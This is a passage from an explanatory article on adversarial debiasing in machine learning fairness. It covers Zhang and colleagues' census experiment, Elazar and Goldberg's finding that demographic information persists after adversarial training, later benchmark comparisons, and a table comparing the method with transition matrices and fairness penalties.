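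Without the projection, the bracket is (2, 4) and the adversary's loss falls by 2η. The predictor becomes more accurate by revealing more about the group, despite the term in the rule that opposes this. Here, α would have to exceed 3 to prevent it. With the projection but without the last term, the adversary's loss would stay the same in theory. In practice, each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradients, and Zhang and colleagues expect the predictor to drift towards lowering the adversary's loss.

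A large α causes a different problem. Above about 5.3 in this example, the predictor's own loss rises too.

Many later versions drop the projection from this rule and use gradient reversal, which multiplies the adversary's gradient by a negative number before passing it to the predictor.

### The census experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial debiasing on the Adult data, predicting who earns over $50,000 and aiming for equalized odds between men and women. The predictor, a logistic regression, and the adversary were both simple models. On 16,281 test records, debiasing lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%.

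| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The gap in true positive rates shrank from 8.2 percentage points to 1.1, and the gap in false positive rates from 6.7 to 0.5. Most of the reduction came from levelling down. The model correctly identified 222 fewer high-earning men and only two more high-earning women, and it wrongly labelled 193 more women as high earners.

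Neither remaining gap was statistically significant, but the test set had only 590 high-earning women, so the actual gap in true positive rates could be as large as 5 points. Zhang and colleagues also trained each version only once, so it is unclear how much the result would vary between runs.

That variation matters because training was difficult. Early models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Raising α with the square root of the number of steps while shrinking the step size helped. They call the method "hard to get right and often touchy", because the wrong settings quickly make training diverge.

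### What a failed adversary shows

Zhang and colleagues prove that if even the best possible adversary can't lower its loss by using the score, the whole score satisfies the chosen criterion. A real adversary may fail to do this for other reasons. Their proof that training leads to this point assumes that training converges and that the losses have a convenient shape, which they acknowledge neural networks usually lack.

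A developer who measures the adversary's failure by its accuracy can also miss a gap between the groups. In the running example, an adversary that knows only the outcome does best by guessing group 1 for every repayer and group 2 for every defaulter, which is right 62.5% of the time. Group 1 has more repayers than group 2 in every bin, and group 2 has more defaulters in every bin, so seeing the score never changes the best guess. The adversary's accuracy stays at 62.5%, although the true positive rates differ by 12 points at the strict cutoff. Its cross-entropy loss, which also depends on how confident each guess is, falls only from 0.659 to 0.649. After the remap for equalized odds, the loss returns to 0.659.

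An adversary can also be too simple to detect group differences in the scores. In the earlier example, the averaged scores are 0.26, 0.5 and 0.74 for group 1 and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for group 2. Repayers have the same average score in both groups, and so do defaulters, so an adversary that fits a straight line for each outcome learns nothing about group from the scores. An adversary that could look up individual scores would identify the group of the 1,260 borrowers, out of 2,000, who are outside the middle bin.

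Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, show that even a suitably designed adversary can miss a lot of information about a text's author. They trained networks to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user. The adversary tried to recover a trait of the tweet's author from the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes before its final output. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance in their balanced data. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design as the adversary on the same tweets.

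| Task and trait | Fresh classifier, ordinary training | Fresh classifier, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information but never all of it, probably because the network had learned to defeat one particular adversary while that adversary was still changing. Larger adversaries, or several at once, reduced the leak further but did not eliminate it. When Elazar and Goldberg made the adversary's weight too large, the network stopped learning its main task.

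A final score is a single number, so it can contain less hidden information than an internal representation. It is also easier to check, because a developer can compare the groups' score distributions directly on held-out records, separately for each outcome, without relying on an adversary. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness methods, states that the AIF360 toolkit's version of adversarial debiasing "leads to a fair classifier", which is too strong a claim without such a check.

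A transition matrix gives the developer firmer control over the gap between groups than adversarial debiasing does, because its tolerance limits the gap directly. Hsu and colleagues don't expect their constraints to hold exactly on new records, however. The α in adversarial debiasing, like λ in a fairness penalty, sets no such limit, and a larger α may not even reduce the gap.

### Later tests

*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of methods that build fairness into training, is the largest comparison, with 45,079 experiments, mostly on tabular data and images. For most methods, a stronger fairness setting gave a smaller gap between groups, but results for adversarial debiasing were scattered across the range of accuracy and fairness. HSIC, a penalty on the statistical dependence between score and group, gave the best trade-off overall, though it did less well on images.

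The test used gradient reversal, so it doesn't show whether the projection would have helped. Not all adversarial methods are unstable. A related method that works on an internal representation had the steadiest fairness results during training.

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on the Adult data with neural networks. The gaps between men and women are in percentage points, and the figures after ± show the spread across runs.

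| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on average scores | 82.4% ± 0.4 | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
| Liu and colleagues' penalty | 83.0% ± 0.5 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 2.4 ± 1.2 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.6% ± 1.3 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Hardt and colleagues' correction | 80.3% ± 0.8 | 5.8 ± 1.7 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |

The adversarial result is so poor that bad tuning is a likely cause. An uncorrected network in Han and colleagues' tests on the same data had gaps of 16.7 and 7.9 points and an accuracy of 85.4%. If the two setups are comparable, the adversary lowered accuracy without narrowing the gaps. Liu and colleagues were promoting their own penalty, for which they tried 15 strengths between 0.000001 and 150, compared with ten between 0.5 and 3.5 for the adversary.

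In the last row, Hardt and colleagues' correction had the smallest equal opportunity gap but also the lowest accuracy, and remapping could have the same problem. Their correction aims for exact equality, while a penalty can leave some gap, so the accuracies aren't directly comparable.

Adversarial debiasing did much better in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025), where it performed about as well as an adjustment to a finished model on three datasets. Both methods brought the ratio between the groups' acceptance rates to within 5% of equality. Their accuracies differed by less than 0.1 percentage points on every dataset and were 0.4 to 2.4 points below the uncorrected model's. The paper calls its target equalized odds, but equal acceptance rates are demographic parity.

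These results suggest that, on tabular data, a well-tuned adversary can match a correction applied after training, but they give little reason to prefer the adversary. Cruz and Hardt's large study, which favored adjusting a finished score, didn't include adversarial debiasing.

Accuracy comparisons can also mislead when methods accept different numbers of people. *Reranking individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) reports that one fairness method predicted high incomes for 0.5% of people in the Adult data and another for 39.3%, when the true share was 23.9%. A lender should compare methods at the acceptance rate it will use.

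### Where adversarial training has an advantage

Unlike a transition matrix, adversarial training doesn't require a score to sort into bins or a fixed set of groups. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model completed analogies such as "he is to she as doctor is to what?" by producing a list of numbers that represented a word. Before the correction, the top answers included "nanny", "fiancée" and "maid". Afterwards they included "obstetrician", "pediatrician" and "dentist", although "nurse" stayed first. The protected trait can also be continuous, such as age in years, whereas a matrix would require the developer to divide people into age groups.

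A second advantage, shared with many fairness penalties, is that the predictor doesn't need to know a new applicant's group unless group membership was an input in training. If it was, the predictor may learn to adjust for group explicitly. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with two groups coded 0 and 1, the ordinary model gave group membership a weight of +0.7. The adversarially trained model gave it a weight of −0.6, which offset the group difference in its other input. A lender that can't legally use a matrix couldn't use that model either.

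Adversarial training can also produce an adjustment to a finished score. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) does this without using each person's group at decision time. On law school and COMPAS data, it beat another method that didn't use the group, but a method that used the group did better than both. Another option is to predict each applicant's group, as Xian and Zhao do.

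The third advantage is that the same representation can be used for many scores. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras and colleagues, 2018) considers a data owner who prepares a representation for others to use. If the representation has the same distribution in every group, any score calculated from it alone satisfies demographic parity, so the owner doesn't need to know what later users will predict. Remapping requires new transition matrices for every new score. But a model that a later user trains on the representation, like Elazar and Goldberg's fresh classifier, may recover group information that the adversary missed.

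There is little evidence that adversarial training is especially suited to images and text, though it is often considered so because the model learns its own features from them. Han and colleagues left adversarial debiasing out of their text experiment. If the model's final output is a score, a transition matrix works the same way whether the input was a photograph or a loan application. *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models* (2024) notes that adversarial training has to start from scratch with the whole training set, while corrections after training can use a subset.

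Adversarial training can also change the order of people within a group. Goethals and colleagues prove that this is justified only if the bias in the data affects members of the same group differently. For example, if women's recorded incomes are 10% too low at every level of education, their order is already right, and separate cutoffs are enough. If the bias is uneven, reordering could help, but the adversary detects only differences between groups, so nothing steers the training towards the right order within a group.

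### The three methods compared

| | Transition matrix | Fairness penalty | Adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Past scores and groups, usually outcomes, and each new person's group | Training data with groups, and the ability to retrain | The same as a penalty, plus a second model and gradient-based training |
| Guarantees | A gap within the tolerance on the fitting data, and approximately on new data | Usually a smaller gap as λ rises, but no set limit | Fairness only if the best possible adversary would fail |
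| Costs | Less information in the score, and usually random draws for equalized odds | Some accuracy, and retraining for each new setting | The same as a penalty, plus more tuning and repeated runs |
| Typical failure | Bins with too few records, or users who undo the correction | Equal averages that hide gaps at particular cutoffs | Training that diverges, or an adversary that misses what a fresh one would find |
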